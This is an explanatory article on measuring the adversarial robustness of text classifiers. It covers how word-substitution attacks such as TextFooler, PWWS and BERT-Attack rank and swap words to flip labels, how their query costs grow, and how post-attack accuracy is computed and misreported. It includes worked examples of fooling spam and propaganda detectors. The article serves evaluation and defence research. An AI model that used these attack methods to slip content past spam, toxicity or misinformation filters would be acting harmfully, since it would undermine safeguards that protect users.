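# Measuring adversarial robustness with post-attack accuracy under an unlimited query budget

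## How word-substitution attacks test a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list. For example, it may label a message as spam or not spam, a review as positive or negative, or a news article as one of four topics. Its accuracy is the share of test texts that it labels correctly. In a word-substitution attack, an attacker rewrites each test text, usually by swapping a few words for near-synonyms, to try to make the classifier mislabel it. Post-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Researchers use it to judge adversarial robustness, which is how well a model performs when someone is trying to fool it.

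According to *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark dataset of attacks on text classifiers, such attacks go back nearly twenty years, to spammers evading spam filters. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes one early trick, padding a spam message with innocent words. But with enough padding the message might stop being spam, and then the filter would be right to let it through.

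Researchers define an adversarial example as an altered input that the classifier gets wrong even though the correct answer has not changed. The idea became popular in image recognition, where an attacker can change pixels by amounts too small to see. In text, a reader can see every changed word, and a single word can change the meaning. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that guesses a person's gender from a sentence. Changing "she" to "he" flips the model's answer, but it also changes the correct answer, so the attack is invalid.

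Word-substitution attacks replace individual words, which changes the text more than misspelling a word ("herat" for "heart") but less than paraphrasing a whole sentence. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a film review that complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot". The attack replaced each "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier labeled the original review negative with 78.0% confidence and the altered one positive with 59.8% confidence.

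### What the attacker sees

The attacker usually cannot see inside the model under attack, called the victim model. This is known as the black-box setting. Gao and colleagues give the example of Perspective API, a Google service that predicts whether a message is toxic. Anyone can submit a sentence and see its rating, but the model itself stays on Google's servers. Each text sent to the model, together with the answer it returns, is a query. A white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters and can use them to calculate which words most affect its decision, while a black-box attacker has to work this out from queries.

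How much a query reveals depends on what the victim model returns. In a score-based attack, the model returns a confidence score with its label, so the attacker can see the score change even when the label stays the same. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a score-based attack that deletes each word in turn, records how much the confidence in the correct label changes, and then replaces words in order of their influence. The ranking takes about one query per word, so for a 43-word news item the attacker makes about 43 queries before trying any replacements.

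Choosing carefully which words to replace makes the attack much more effective. Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT, a widely used language model they had adapted to sort news items from AG News, a standard test set, into four topics. The attack reduced the model's accuracy to 12.5%. When they changed the same share of each text but picked the words to replace at random, accuracy stayed at 80.8%.

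A label-only attacker (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label") gets no such guidance, because the model returns the same label whether a failed substitution came close to changing it or not. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, therefore start by finding a text that the model already misclassifies. Their program swaps words for random synonyms until the label flips or it has replaced 30% of the words. It then restores original words for as long as the label stays wrong. Finally, it uses a genetic algorithm to generate variants of the result, keeping those that still fool the model and are closer in meaning to the original. They report higher success rates than earlier attacks that had more information.

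Researchers disagree about which kind of access is realistic. Maheshwary and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a deployed system reveals confidence scores. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, think a strict black box is too restrictive, since developers tend to reuse popular designs and an attacker can guess which one. In what they call a grey-box setting, the attacker sees the scores, the general architecture and the training data, but not the model's internal weights. Which view is right depends on the service. Post-attack accuracy measured with a score-based attack reflects robustness against an attacker who can see scores, and a service that returns only labels may never face such an attacker.

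### The four parts of an attack

Published attacks are more similar than they look. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library that reimplements sixteen of them, building each from the same four kinds of component.

The goal function determines from the victim model's output whether the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. A spammer, for example, needs spam to be labeled "not spam". Constraints define which rewritten texts count as valid. A typical set requires a replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word, limits the share of words that may change, and sets a minimum similarity between the old and new sentences, as measured by a separate language model. The transformation generates the rewrites, which in a word-substitution attack means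 supplying a list of candidate words for each position. The search method determines which of the permitted rewrites to send to the victim model, and in what order.

The transformation and constraints together define the search space, which is every text the rules allow the attacker to reach. The search method only determines how much of that space the attacker explores. Researchers have often changed the search space and the search method at the same time. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) complain that new search methods were often introduced with new word lists or looser constraints, so nobody could tell which change had raised the success rate. One of their examples is TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues compared with the earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues even though the two attacks filtered their rewrites with different tools.

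### Where the candidate words come from

Both of those attacks draw their candidates from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words lie close together. Antonyms can also lie close together, so both teams use "counter-fitted" embeddings, which other researchers had adjusted so that a word's nearest neighbours are its synonyms. Jin and colleagues take up to 50 neighbours per word above a similarity threshold of 0.7. They note that a longer list or a lower threshold would yield more varied candidates but stray further from the original meaning.

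WordNet, a lexical database of English, avoids the antonym problem because it lists synonyms explicitly. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses it to build an attack called PWWS. WordNet's synonym lists are short, however, and many proper nouns have no entry. PWWS therefore also replaces a named person, place or organisation with another of the same type, chosen from names that do not occur in texts of the correct class. Ren and colleagues call the resulting shift in meaning slight. That seems fair if the label is a news topic, but less so if the facts in the article matter.

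Zang and colleagues used HowNet, a knowledge base that describes over a hundred thousand English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes, or minimal units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. HowNet gives more candidate substitutes than WordNet because it covers all kinds of words.

The remaining common source of candidate words is a masked language model, a network trained to fill in blanks. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) runs BERT over the sentence and takes its most likely predictions at each position. It leaves the original word in place because, if it blanked out "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. The candidates suit their context, but BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

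The table lists the components of these five attacks as the TextAttack library implements them. All five also leave stop words such as "the" and "when" unchanged.

| Attack | Candidate words | Constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | Embedding neighbours | Cap on share of words changed; embedding distance; language-model check | Genetic algorithm |
| Jin and colleagues (TextFooler) | Embedding neighbours | Embedding distance; part of speech; sentence similarity | Most influential words first |
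| Ren and colleagues (PWWS) | WordNet | None further | Most influential words first |
| Zang and colleagues | HowNet (same part of speech only) | None further | Particle swarm |
| Li and colleagues (BERT-Attack) | Masked language model | Cap on share of words changed; sentence similarity | Most influential words first |

The choice of word source can matter more than the choice of search method. Yoo and colleagues attacked one BERT classifier of Yelp reviews using the same simple search method with three word sources. The attack changed the classifier's label for 39.5% of the texts with embedding neighbours, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet. The similarity filters also differed somewhat, so the word source does not account for the whole difference. When they kept to embedding neighbours and varied the search method, the success rate ranged only from 29.9% to 47.2%.

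### From "Despite" to "Given"

Przybyła and colleagues maintain BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation. One of its tasks is to spot sentences that use propaganda techniques. A test sentence opens "Despite the hysteria of the left" and insists that the Trump administration has been firm with Russia. Human annotators had marked it as propaganda. The victim model, a BiLSTM, is an older type of neural network that reads a text in both directions. It also classified the sentence as propaganda, with 94.76% certainty.

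BERT-Attack then tested 26 reformulations of the sentence, with no limit on its queries, and stopped at one that changes only the first word, from "Despite" to "Given". The classifier's label changed to "no propaganda", with 54.65% certainty.

BERT-Attack probably tried only a handful of replacements in its 26 attempts, because it begins by masking each word in turn to see which ones matter, and the sentence has 23 words. The size of the drop in the classifier's confidence is also notable, since the loaded phrase about hysteria is still there and the substitution involved a conjunction-like word that has little to do with propaganda.

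Przybyła and colleagues count this as a good adversarial example because it changed the classifier's decision but hardly changed the meaning. Strictly, "given" changes the meaning by turning a concession into a reason, but the sentence is still propaganda, and the test is about that label.

### Where the measure came from

Gao and colleagues reported accuracy before and after an attack as early as January 2018, for a program that misspells words. With at most 30 character edits per text, one version of the program cut a classifier's accuracy on AG News from 90.5% to 24.8%. They did not list query counts beside those figures.

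Three months later, Alzantot and colleagues reported success rates instead: 97% on film reviews and 70% on textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They attacked only texts that the victim model had labelled correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes would not affect the result. This is a clean way to compare attacks, but it leaves out how often the classifier fails without an attack, which a person deploying it would also want to know.

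In July 2019, two papers presented accuracy before and after an attack as their central results. Ren and colleagues reported that their WordNet attack reduced a film-review classifier's accuracy from 84.86% to 2.00%. Jin and colleagues called the two figures "original accuracy" and "after-attack accuracy" and listed the number of queries in the same table. In 2020, Li and colleagues reported the same three figures for BERT-Attack and compared it with earlier attacks. BERT's original accuracy on AG News was 94.2%. The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues reduced it to 51% with an average of 3,495 queries per text, TextFooler to 12.5% with 357, and BERT-Attack to 10.6% with 213.

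These papers all evaluate attacks. Jin and colleagues treat a wider gap between accuracy before and after the attack as a sign of a more successful attack, and use the query count to measure its efficiency. If the same table is used to grade a classifier, the spread in post-attack accuracy from 51% to 10.6% is a problem, because the task and the pre-attack accuracy are the same in every case.

Ideally, an evaluator would know whether any permitted rewrite of a text changes its label, but checking every rewrite is rarely possible. Yoo and colleagues calculate that a text of W words with T candidates for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. A 20-word film review with five candidates per word has about 3.7 quadrillion, while TextFooler used 166 queries on average when it attacked BERT on reviews of that length. Post-attack accuracy counts a text that survives the attack as correct, whether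 it has no harmful rewrite or has one that the search never reached. Lifting the cap on queries allows the search to test more versions, but a method that has tried everything on its own list will still stop with most of them untested.

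## Computing accuracy before and after the attack

The calculation needs only three counts. Let N be the number of test texts, C the number that the victim model labels correctly before any change, and F the number of those C texts whose label the attack flips. Then:

- pre-attack accuracy = C / N
- attack success rate = F / C
- post-attack accuracy = (C − F) / N

The texts that the model got wrong before the attack appear only in N. The attacker has no reason to change them, and they count as errors both before and after the attack.

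The share of correct texts that survive is (C − F) / C, or 1 minus the attack success rate. Multiplying it by C / N cancels the C and leaves post-attack accuracy, so:

post-attack accuracy = pre-attack accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Suppose a model labels 945 of 1,000 texts correctly and the attack flips 752 of them. The success rate is 752 / 945, or 79.6%. The model still labels 193 texts correctly, so its post-attack accuracy is 19.3%, which equals 94.5% × (1 − 79.6%).

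The formula holds only if both accuracies are computed on the same texts and the attack skips those the model already misclassifies. If the attack also ran on those texts, it could accidentally change some predictions to the correct label, and these would then count as correct in the post-attack accuracy.

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reports a test of Gao and colleagues' misspelling attack on a classifier of film reviews. The classifier labelled 157 of 200 reviews correctly (78.5%) before the attack. The attack flipped 128 of those 157 (81.5%), which left 29 of the 200 correct (14.5%). TextAttack marks the attack on each text as successful, failed or skipped, and it skips texts that the model already gets wrong. Post-attack accuracy is therefore the number of failed attacks divided by the total number of texts, including skipped ones.

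### Checking a published result

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared eleven ways of defending a text classifier. Their starting point was an undefended BERT model on AG News. They reported 94.5% accuracy before the attack, 19.1% after TextFooler and a success rate of 79.6%. (TextFooler did more damage in the tests of Jin and colleagues, but Li, Xu and colleagues capped the queries and limited the attack in other ways.)

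The formula gives 19.3%, slightly above the reported 19.1%. The figures differ because Li, Xu and colleagues measured pre-attack accuracy on the whole test set but ran the attacks on a random sample of 1,000 texts from it. Dividing 19.1% by (1 − 79.6%) gives the model's accuracy on that sample, about 93.6%. Accuracy on a random sample of 1,000 will often differ from accuracy on the full set by that much. The same calculation for two other attacks on the model, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, gives 94.0% and 93.8%.

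They define the success rate ambiguously, as the number of flipped texts divided by "all texts attempted". If that meant all 1,000 texts, the attack would have flipped 796 and left 191 correct, so the model could have made only 13 errors before the attack, far too few for 94.5% accuracy. They must have left out the texts that the model already misclassified, as TextAttack, the library they used, does by default.

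The same division can expose mistakes. For one defended model, Li, Xu and colleagues list 45.2% accuracy after TextFooler and a success rate of 55.3%, which would require a pre-attack accuracy of 101%, so at least one of the two numbers must be a misprint. They also report 92.3% pre-attack accuracy on IMDB film reviews for a defence called RanMASK, but the figures for all three attacks imply about 86.5%. A gap of nearly six points on 1,000 texts is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so the defended model was probably less accurate in the attack runs than in the ordinary test.

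### What to divide by

Researchers use different denominators. The hypothetical run of 1,000 texts yields five different percentages, several of which a reader could confuse with one another.

| Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 193 / 1,000 | 19.3% | Post-attack accuracy |
| 193 / 945 | 20.4% | Share of initially correct texts that survive |
| 752 / 945 | 79.6% | Attack success rate |
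| 752 / 1,000 | 75.2% | Accuracy lost to the attack |
| 807 / 1,000 | 80.7% | Share of all texts wrong after the attack |

Confusing 19.3% with 20.4% causes the most trouble, because authors call both figures accuracy. The software library Holistic AI, for instance, documents a measure that counts only samples the model classified correctly before the attack. A model whose correct predictions no attack can change scores 100% on that measure, even if it mislabels half of all unaltered texts.

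The gap between the two figures equals the surviving share multiplied by the model's pre-attack error rate. The choice between them therefore hardly matters for a fragile model, and the gap is widest for a model that resists attacks well but makes many mistakes before the attack.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, present such a model. They train classifiers so that small changes to the input have a limited effect on the output. One of them, a convolutional network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics, has a pre-attack accuracy of 63.3%. Under a particle-swarm attack, they report an "accuracy under attack" of 90.7%. The second figure is higher because they measured pre-attack accuracy on the full test set but ran the attack on 1,000 texts that the model had labelled correctly. Multiplying the two figures gives a post-attack accuracy of about 57.4%.

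This matters for the paper's main claim, that the new method beats its predecessor by up to 23.4 points. Bouri and Saoud (2025) also report the predecessor's score in that comparison, 67.3%, in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*. They attacked 1,000 randomly sampled test texts and did not say that the model had to have labelled them correctly. In their main table for the same two types of network, every accuracy under attack is also lower than the corresponding pre-attack accuracy, as expected if the sample includes texts the model mislabels without an attack.

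If so, the comparison mixes two scales. On the scale of all texts, the older method has 67.3% and the newer one 57.4%, so the gain of 23.4 points becomes a loss of about 10. On the scale of initially correct texts, the older method keeps about 92.4% (67.3 / 72.8) and the newer one 90.7%, a difference too small to show which is better. Across both data sets, both types of network and all three attacks, the older method is ahead in all twelve cases on the scale of all texts, although in some only narrowly.

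Bouri and colleagues also describe the 90.7% as certified accuracy, but it comes from running attacks and not from a proof.

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines post-attack accuracy as the share of adversarial documents that the model still labels correctly. The definition doesn't specify whether a text that the model mislabeled before the attack counts as an adversarial document, and the results tables don't report pre-attack accuracy. Both readings give almost the same number, because the model labels only about 2% or less of the texts correctly after the attack on the classification tasks. The paper also uses the term for chatbots, where it means the share of responses that a separate safety model classifies as harmless. This share isn't measured against correct labels, so it isn't comparable with a classifier's accuracy.

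Another option is to attack only the texts that every model in the comparison gets right. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) did this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* for reward models, which score chatbot answers. They removed every prompt on which any model scored a bad answer above the good one before the attack, then sampled 100 of the rest. All the models are then tested on the same prompts and start from 100% accuracy. But these prompts are easier than average, and adding one weak model to the comparison can change the set for all the others. The resulting attack success rates can rank those models against each other, but should not be combined with a pre-attack accuracy from the full test set.

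### When the two measures disagree

A model can have higher post-attack accuracy than another and still lose a larger share of its correct answers. Suppose model A labels 950 of 1,000 texts correctly and an attack flips 60% of those labels, leaving 380 correct, a post-attack accuracy of 38.0%. Model B labels 800 correctly and the attack flips 54% of them, leaving 368, or 36.8%. Model A looks more robust by post-attack accuracy, even though the attack has a lower success rate against model B.

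The reversal happens when the ratio between the models' accuracies before the attack is larger than the ratio between the shares of correct texts they keep. A starts with 1.19 times as many correct texts as B (950 / 800), while B keeps 1.15 times as large a share of its own (46% / 40%). Because 1.19 is slightly larger than 1.15, A still has more correct texts after the attack.

Two older defences in the results of Bouri and Saoud show the same pattern on a larger scale. Both protect a BiLSTM network on Yahoo! Answers against the WordNet attack of Ren and colleagues. With interval bound propagation, which trains a model on the worst output that any allowed substitution could produce, accuracy falls from 54.3% to 47.3% under attack. With ATFL, which trains on attacked texts, it falls from 73.6% to 61.7%. The implied attack success rates are about 13% and 16%, so interval bound propagation looks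 slightly better by that measure, but it classifies 14 percentage points fewer of the texts correctly under attack.

Post-attack accuracy is more useful than the success rate for deciding which model to deploy, because a wrong label does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused it. The success rate measures only how likely an attack is to overturn a correct answer, which is useful for studying how a defence works. When two attacks run on the same model and texts, both metrics give the same ranking, because pre-attack accuracy is fixed and the attack with the higher success rate always leaves the lower post-attack accuracy.

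An evaluator should report pre-attack accuracy alongside either figure, preferably on the same sample. If there is room, the evaluator should also report the raw counts N, C and F, since a reader can calculate every other figure from them.

### How much of a difference is chance

Attacks are slow, so researchers usually run them on a sample of the test set, and a different sample would give a slightly different result. If a share p of n randomly chosen texts survives, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n). For undefended BERT, with 19.1% of 1,000 texts surviving, this is 1.24 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.4 points, either way, which gives a range of about 16.7% to 21.5% for accuracy on the whole test set.

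The error is largest near 50%, where it reaches ±3.1 points for 1,000 texts. It also grows as the sample shrinks, so the 14.5% in TextAttack's example of 200 reviews has an error of about ±4.9 points.

Many published differences are smaller than this. In the AG News results of Li, Xu and colleagues, training BERT on adversarial examples leaves 38.6% accuracy after TextFooler, with a success rate of 58.9%. RanMASK leaves 37.9%, with a success rate of 58.7%. Adversarial training therefore does better on post-attack accuracy and RanMASK on success rate. But the accuracies differ by only 0.7 points, or seven texts in a thousand, and the 95% interval for a difference between two independent samples of that size is about ±4.3 points, so it is reasonable to conclude that the experiment did not show which defence is more robust.

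The same goes for models A and B, where an evaluator would need roughly 12,500 texts per model to establish a 1.2-point difference with separate samples. Attacking both models on the same texts usually helps, because texts where both survive or both fail are no evidence of which is better. The calculation then depends on the texts where only one model survives, so the evaluator has to keep the result for each text, not just the totals.

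Readers should also check what a ± sign means. Chen and colleagues report 2.03% ± 0.54 for one of their tests. The 0.54 is one standard error, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. A symmetric interval is only approximate for shares this close to zero. The Wilson interval is a standard alternative that is more accurate near 0% and 100%. If 20 out of 1,000 texts survive, it runs from 1.3% to 3.1%.

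All these intervals account for the random sampling of texts. They do not account for randomness in the search method. A genetic algorithm, for example, may flip the model's predictions on a different set of texts when run a second time.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Post-attack accuracy can never exceed pre-attack accuracy when both are measured on the same texts. A defence that lowers pre-attack accuracy therefore also lowers the highest post-attack accuracy it can reach. Many researchers expect defences to lower pre-attack accuracy, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two explanations from earlier work. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict for some kinds of data. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict to patterns that help a model predict the label on ordinary inputs but that a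 small change can destroy. A model that learns to ignore these patterns becomes harder to fool but loses some information that helps it predict labels.

The loss of pre-attack accuracy from robust training is well documented for image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the pre-attack accuracy of 186 classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes with that of ordinary models of the same or similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmarks. For about half of the robust models, Bunzel had no figure for an ordinary model of the exact design and used a model of similar design instead. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by at most 0.4 points.

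The loss is easy to overlook because, as Bunzel points out, papers on robust models usually compare them with other robust models. A robust model with 84% accuracy may have lost 2 points or 10, and the reader cannot tell which without the accuracy of an undefended model.

The evidence for text is more mixed. All eleven defences that Li, Xu and colleagues tested on AG News raised accuracy after the TextFooler attack. Six of them lowered pre-attack accuracy, from 94.5% to as little as 91.7% for RanMASK, while the other five raised it slightly. During training, those five all shift the numbers that represent each word in the direction that most increases the model's error. The researchers' own FreeLB++ had the highest post-attack accuracy of the five, with 95.1% before TextFooler and 51.5% after it.

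A trade-off still appeared when they varied the strength of this training by changing how many steps the program took to find each harmful shift. Pre-attack accuracy peaked at 5 steps and then fell, while accuracy under attack kept improving up to 30 steps.

The two methods from Bouri's group also differ in their effect on pre-attack accuracy. The 2025 method of Bouri and Saoud slightly improved it in three of four combinations of network and data set, and reduced it by 1.7 points in the fourth. The 2026 method of Bouri and colleagues, which adds a further penalty during training, reduced it in all four, by 0.7 to 10.3 points. The largest loss was on IMDB, where accuracy fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. They call the resulting accuracy competitive, but that description is too favorable for a ten-point loss.

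Tamber and colleagues argue that developers need not give up performance for robustness. When they combined several kinds of adversarial training, average performance on ordinary tasks rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for a model that finds passages for a search query and from 61.5 to 62.4 for one that ranks them, and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for a reward model. However, these models did not become very robust. Attacks that took replacement words from a masked language model still succeeded more than 92% of the time against all three when allowed many search steps, though they needed more edits. Performance may have held up partly because the gain in robustness was modest. When the researchers used stronger adversarial training on the reward model, its error on ordinary data rose above that of the version without adversarial training.

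Whether a defense is worth a given loss of pre-attack accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. If attackers alter a share q of the texts, chosen regardless of difficulty, the expected accuracy is pre-attack accuracy × (1 − q × attack success rate). On Yahoo! Answers, the particle-swarm attack reduces the accuracy of Bouri and colleagues' undefended convolutional network from 72.6% to 4.9%, and that of their defended network from 63.3% to about 57.4%. The defended network gives more correct answers overall only if attackers alter more than about 15% of the texts. On AG News, FreeLB++ was more accurate than undefended BERT both before and after each of the three attacks, so choosing between them doesn't require this calculation.

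## How an attack on one text ends

Post-attack accuracy counts a text as correctly classified whenever the attack on it fails, but attacks fail for different reasons. One attack may have tried every replacement on its list, while another may have run out of queries after testing two or three. An evaluator has to know what the attack does with each query to distinguish these cases.

### The greedy attack, one query at a time

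TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack, the three attacks that replace the most influential words first, all use greedy search with word-importance ranking.

TextFooler's ranking takes one query for the original text and one for each deleted word. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BufferSearch*, write out the score that it computes from the answers:

importance of a word = confidence with the word − confidence without it

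Both confidences refer to the correct label. If deleting the word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence in the new label. (Lv and colleagues print this term with its sign reversed, which must be a mistake, because it would lower the ranking of words whose deletion changes the label.) A deletion that changes the label does not end the attack, because a text with a missing word is not a permitted rewrite.

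The attack then takes the highest-ranked word, collects its candidate substitutions and drops any that break the constraints. This filtering uses no queries, because the filters don't use the victim model. Next, the attack queries the victim model once for each remaining candidate, with that candidate substituted into the text. If one of them changes the label, the attack has succeeded. If none does, the attack keeps the candidate that leaves the model with the lowest confidence in the correct label and goes on to the next word. It never returns to a word it has replaced.

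In the pseudocode of Yoo and colleagues, the attack compares the candidates only with each other, so it swaps in the best one even when the swap makes the model more confident.

For a text of W words with T candidates each, the most queries this attack can make is:

1 + W + W × T

The 1 is the query for the original text, W is the number of queries for the ranking, and W × T is the number for the replacements. If the replacement lists differ in length, the last term is the sum of their lengths.

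The table shows a failed attack on an invented five-word film review, "Dull plot, wooden acting, overlong". Each word has four candidates, and the model labels the review negative with 90% confidence.

| Queries | Text sent to the model | Confidence in "negative" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original | 90% |
| 2–6 | The original with each word deleted in turn | 90% |
| 7–10 | Four replacements for "dull" | 80% |
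| 11–14 | Four replacements for "wooden" | 70% |
| 15–18 | Four replacements for "overlong" | 62% |
| 19–22 | Four replacements for "acting" | 57% |
| 23–26 | Four replacements for "plot" | 55% |

That makes 1 + 5 + 20 = 26 queries. The attack has tested 20 of the 3,124 altered texts that the candidate lists allow. Only four of the 20 change exactly one word, because the attack replaces "dull" before it tries replacements for "wooden".

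With a budget of 15 queries, the ranking uses six and the first two words use eight. The one remaining query tests the first candidate for "overlong", and the attack stops there. If the third candidate, "lengthy", would have flipped the label, the text still counts as correct because the attack would have needed 17 queries to reach it. An attack with no cap would reach it, and the text would count as an error.

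A budget of six queries would end the attack before it had tried any replacement. A budget that seems large can do the same on a long text. If a review has 200 words that the attack may replace, scoring the original and ranking the words takes 201 queries, so with a budget of 200 the review survives without the attack testing any permitted rewrite.

Other ways of ranking words take more queries. PWWS masks each word with a placeholder instead of deleting it. It then tests every candidate for every word in the original text, to see how much damage each word's best replacement could do. In TextAttack's code, this step uses only the confidence scores, so the ranking continues even if one of the rewrites changes the label. The worst case rises to 1 + W + 2 × W × T, or 46 queries for the five-word review. Four of those are repeats, because the replacements for the top-ranked word are the same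 texts that the ranking tested. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with HowNet candidates, PWWS ranking took 1,300 queries per successful attack and ranking by deletion took 364.

In Yoo and colleagues' pseudocode, the search ends at the first word that has no valid candidate. If that is the most important word, the attack stops right after the ranking. But in the text they describe the attack as continuing until it succeeds or has changed every word, so a reimplementation should skip words without candidates and continue.

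### Success, exhaustion, a spent budget and an iteration limit

A successful attack is the easiest result to interpret because it produces a rewritten text that the model gets wrong. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on that text.

Candidate exhaustion means that the method has tried every text it would generate. For a deterministic attack such as the greedy one, a larger budget would not change the result. The model has withstood every text this method would choose, which is solid evidence of robustness to this method but not to others that would combine the same words differently.

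An attack that runs out of queries is weaker evidence of robustness than one that runs out of candidates, because it stops with some candidates untried. The model's confidence may have been at 51% and falling when the attack stopped. The evaluator learns only that this attack could not succeed on this text within the query budget.

An iteration limit ends attacks that have no natural stopping point. A genetic algorithm can keep recombining texts indefinitely, so its designer sets the number of rounds in advance. An attack that reaches the limit without succeeding might have succeeded with more rounds or, because the algorithm makes random choices, on another run of the same length.

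Post-attack accuracy counts the model's label as having held whether the attack ended in exhaustion, reached its query budget or hit an iteration limit. Software often doesn't distinguish these cases either. TextAttack's `GoalFunctionResult` class has four statuses: succeeded, searching, maximizing (for attacks that push a score as high as possible instead of aiming for a fixed goal) and skipped. None of them stands for exhaustion or for reaching the budget. A search that ends without success keeps the status "searching", and TextAttack records it as a failed attack whatever the cause.

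An evaluator can recover some of this information, because TextAttack stores the number of queries with each result. If a failed attack used fewer queries than the budget, the search method stopped by itself. If it used the whole budget, the cap almost certainly stopped it, though the search could also have finished on its last permitted query.

The split between these endings can matter more than the post-attack accuracy itself. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, the attack flipped 752 and 193 survived, for a post-attack accuracy of 19.3%. Suppose this was a greedy attack with a query budget, and it ran out of queries on 150 of the survivors and out of candidates on the other 43. Without the budget, the attack would still flip the 752, since it would begin with the same queries, and it would still fail on the 43. It could flip any number of the remaining 150, so post-attack accuracy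 would lie between 4.3% and 19.3%. If the attack had instead run out of queries on 43 texts and out of candidates on 150, the range would be 15.0% to 19.3%.

### How many queries each search method needs

Ranking the words once, at the start, is a shortcut. Plain greedy search skips the ranking. In each round, it tries every candidate at every unchanged word and keeps the single best change. For the five-word review, this would take up to 20 queries in the first round, then 16, 12, 8 and 4, for a total of up to 61 including the query for the original text.

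Beam search works the same way but keeps several texts after each round instead of one. With a beam width of 8, it builds on the eight best texts, so each round after the first can take up to eight times as many queries.

The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of altered texts. In each round it combines pairs of them, favouring those that lowered the model's confidence most, then picks a random word in each new text and tries that word's candidates. Zang and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, which also keeps a population. It tries the candidates for every word in each text before choosing one change, and it mixes each text with the best ones found so far.

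Yoo and colleagues worked out how the number of queries grows for each method. In the table, W is the number of words, T the number of candidates per word, b the beam width, p the population size and g the number of rounds. The five-word column uses T = 4, b = 8, p = 60 and g = 20. Its first three figures are exact upper limits. Its last two are rough because their growth formulas leave out constant factors. The last two columns give the average number of queries that Yoo and colleagues measured for successful attacks on BERT, with embedding neighbours as candidates.

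| Search method | Grows with | Five-word review | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | W × T | 26 | 29 | 189 |
| Greedy, no ranking | W² × T | 61 | 35 | 810 |
| Beam search | b × W² × T | 341 | 175 | 5,546 |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T | about 4,800 | 516 | 5,098 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | about 24,000 | 2,413 | 20,279 |

Doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the worst-case number of queries for ranked greedy search and quadruples it for plain greedy search and beam search. Measured query counts fit this pattern. The two greedy methods needed about the same number of queries on short film reviews, but on the much longer Yelp reviews plain greedy search needed more than four times as many as ranked greedy search.

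On very short texts, ranking the words first can use more queries than it saves. In a textual entailment task, ranked greedy search took 22 queries per success and plain greedy search took 7. The strict similarity filters probably left few candidates to test, so ranking could save few queries.

The formula for the genetic algorithm's query count does not include text length, yet the measured average rose tenfold from film reviews to Yelp reviews. The formula gives the maximum number of queries, and an attack that succeeds in an early round uses far fewer. Longer texts probably take more rounds.

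These averages also leave out the failed attacks. A greedy attack that fails has gone through its whole list, so an evaluator cannot determine from these averages how large a budget a greedy attack needs to exhaust its list.

In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, excluding one outlier, particle swarm optimisation made 6.3 times as many queries as beam search with a width of 8, for a success rate only 1.2% higher on average. On a text as short as the five-word review, most of its 24,000 queries would have to be repeats, because such a text has far fewer possible altered versions.

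### Limits that remain when queries are unlimited

Yoo and colleagues say each method in their main comparison could query the model without limit, but the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation ran for at most 20 rounds with a population of 60. No method could change the same word twice, and every rewrite had to pass similarity checks with a threshold of 0.9.

Such limits are easy to miss because they are among an attack's default settings. TextAttack's version of the attack by Alzantot and colleagues uses the same population of 60 and 20 rounds. It also changes at most 20% of the words, keeps only the four candidates per position that a language model rates highest, and rejects replacements whose embeddings are too far from the original word's. The population size and number of rounds are defaults of TextAttack's search method, so they apply even if a user never sets them.

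Another attack in the library, an improved genetic algorithm from 2019, allows at most 50 candidates per word, although a comment in its code labels the number "Unrestricted (50)". TextAttack also limits this attack to five replacements at any one position.

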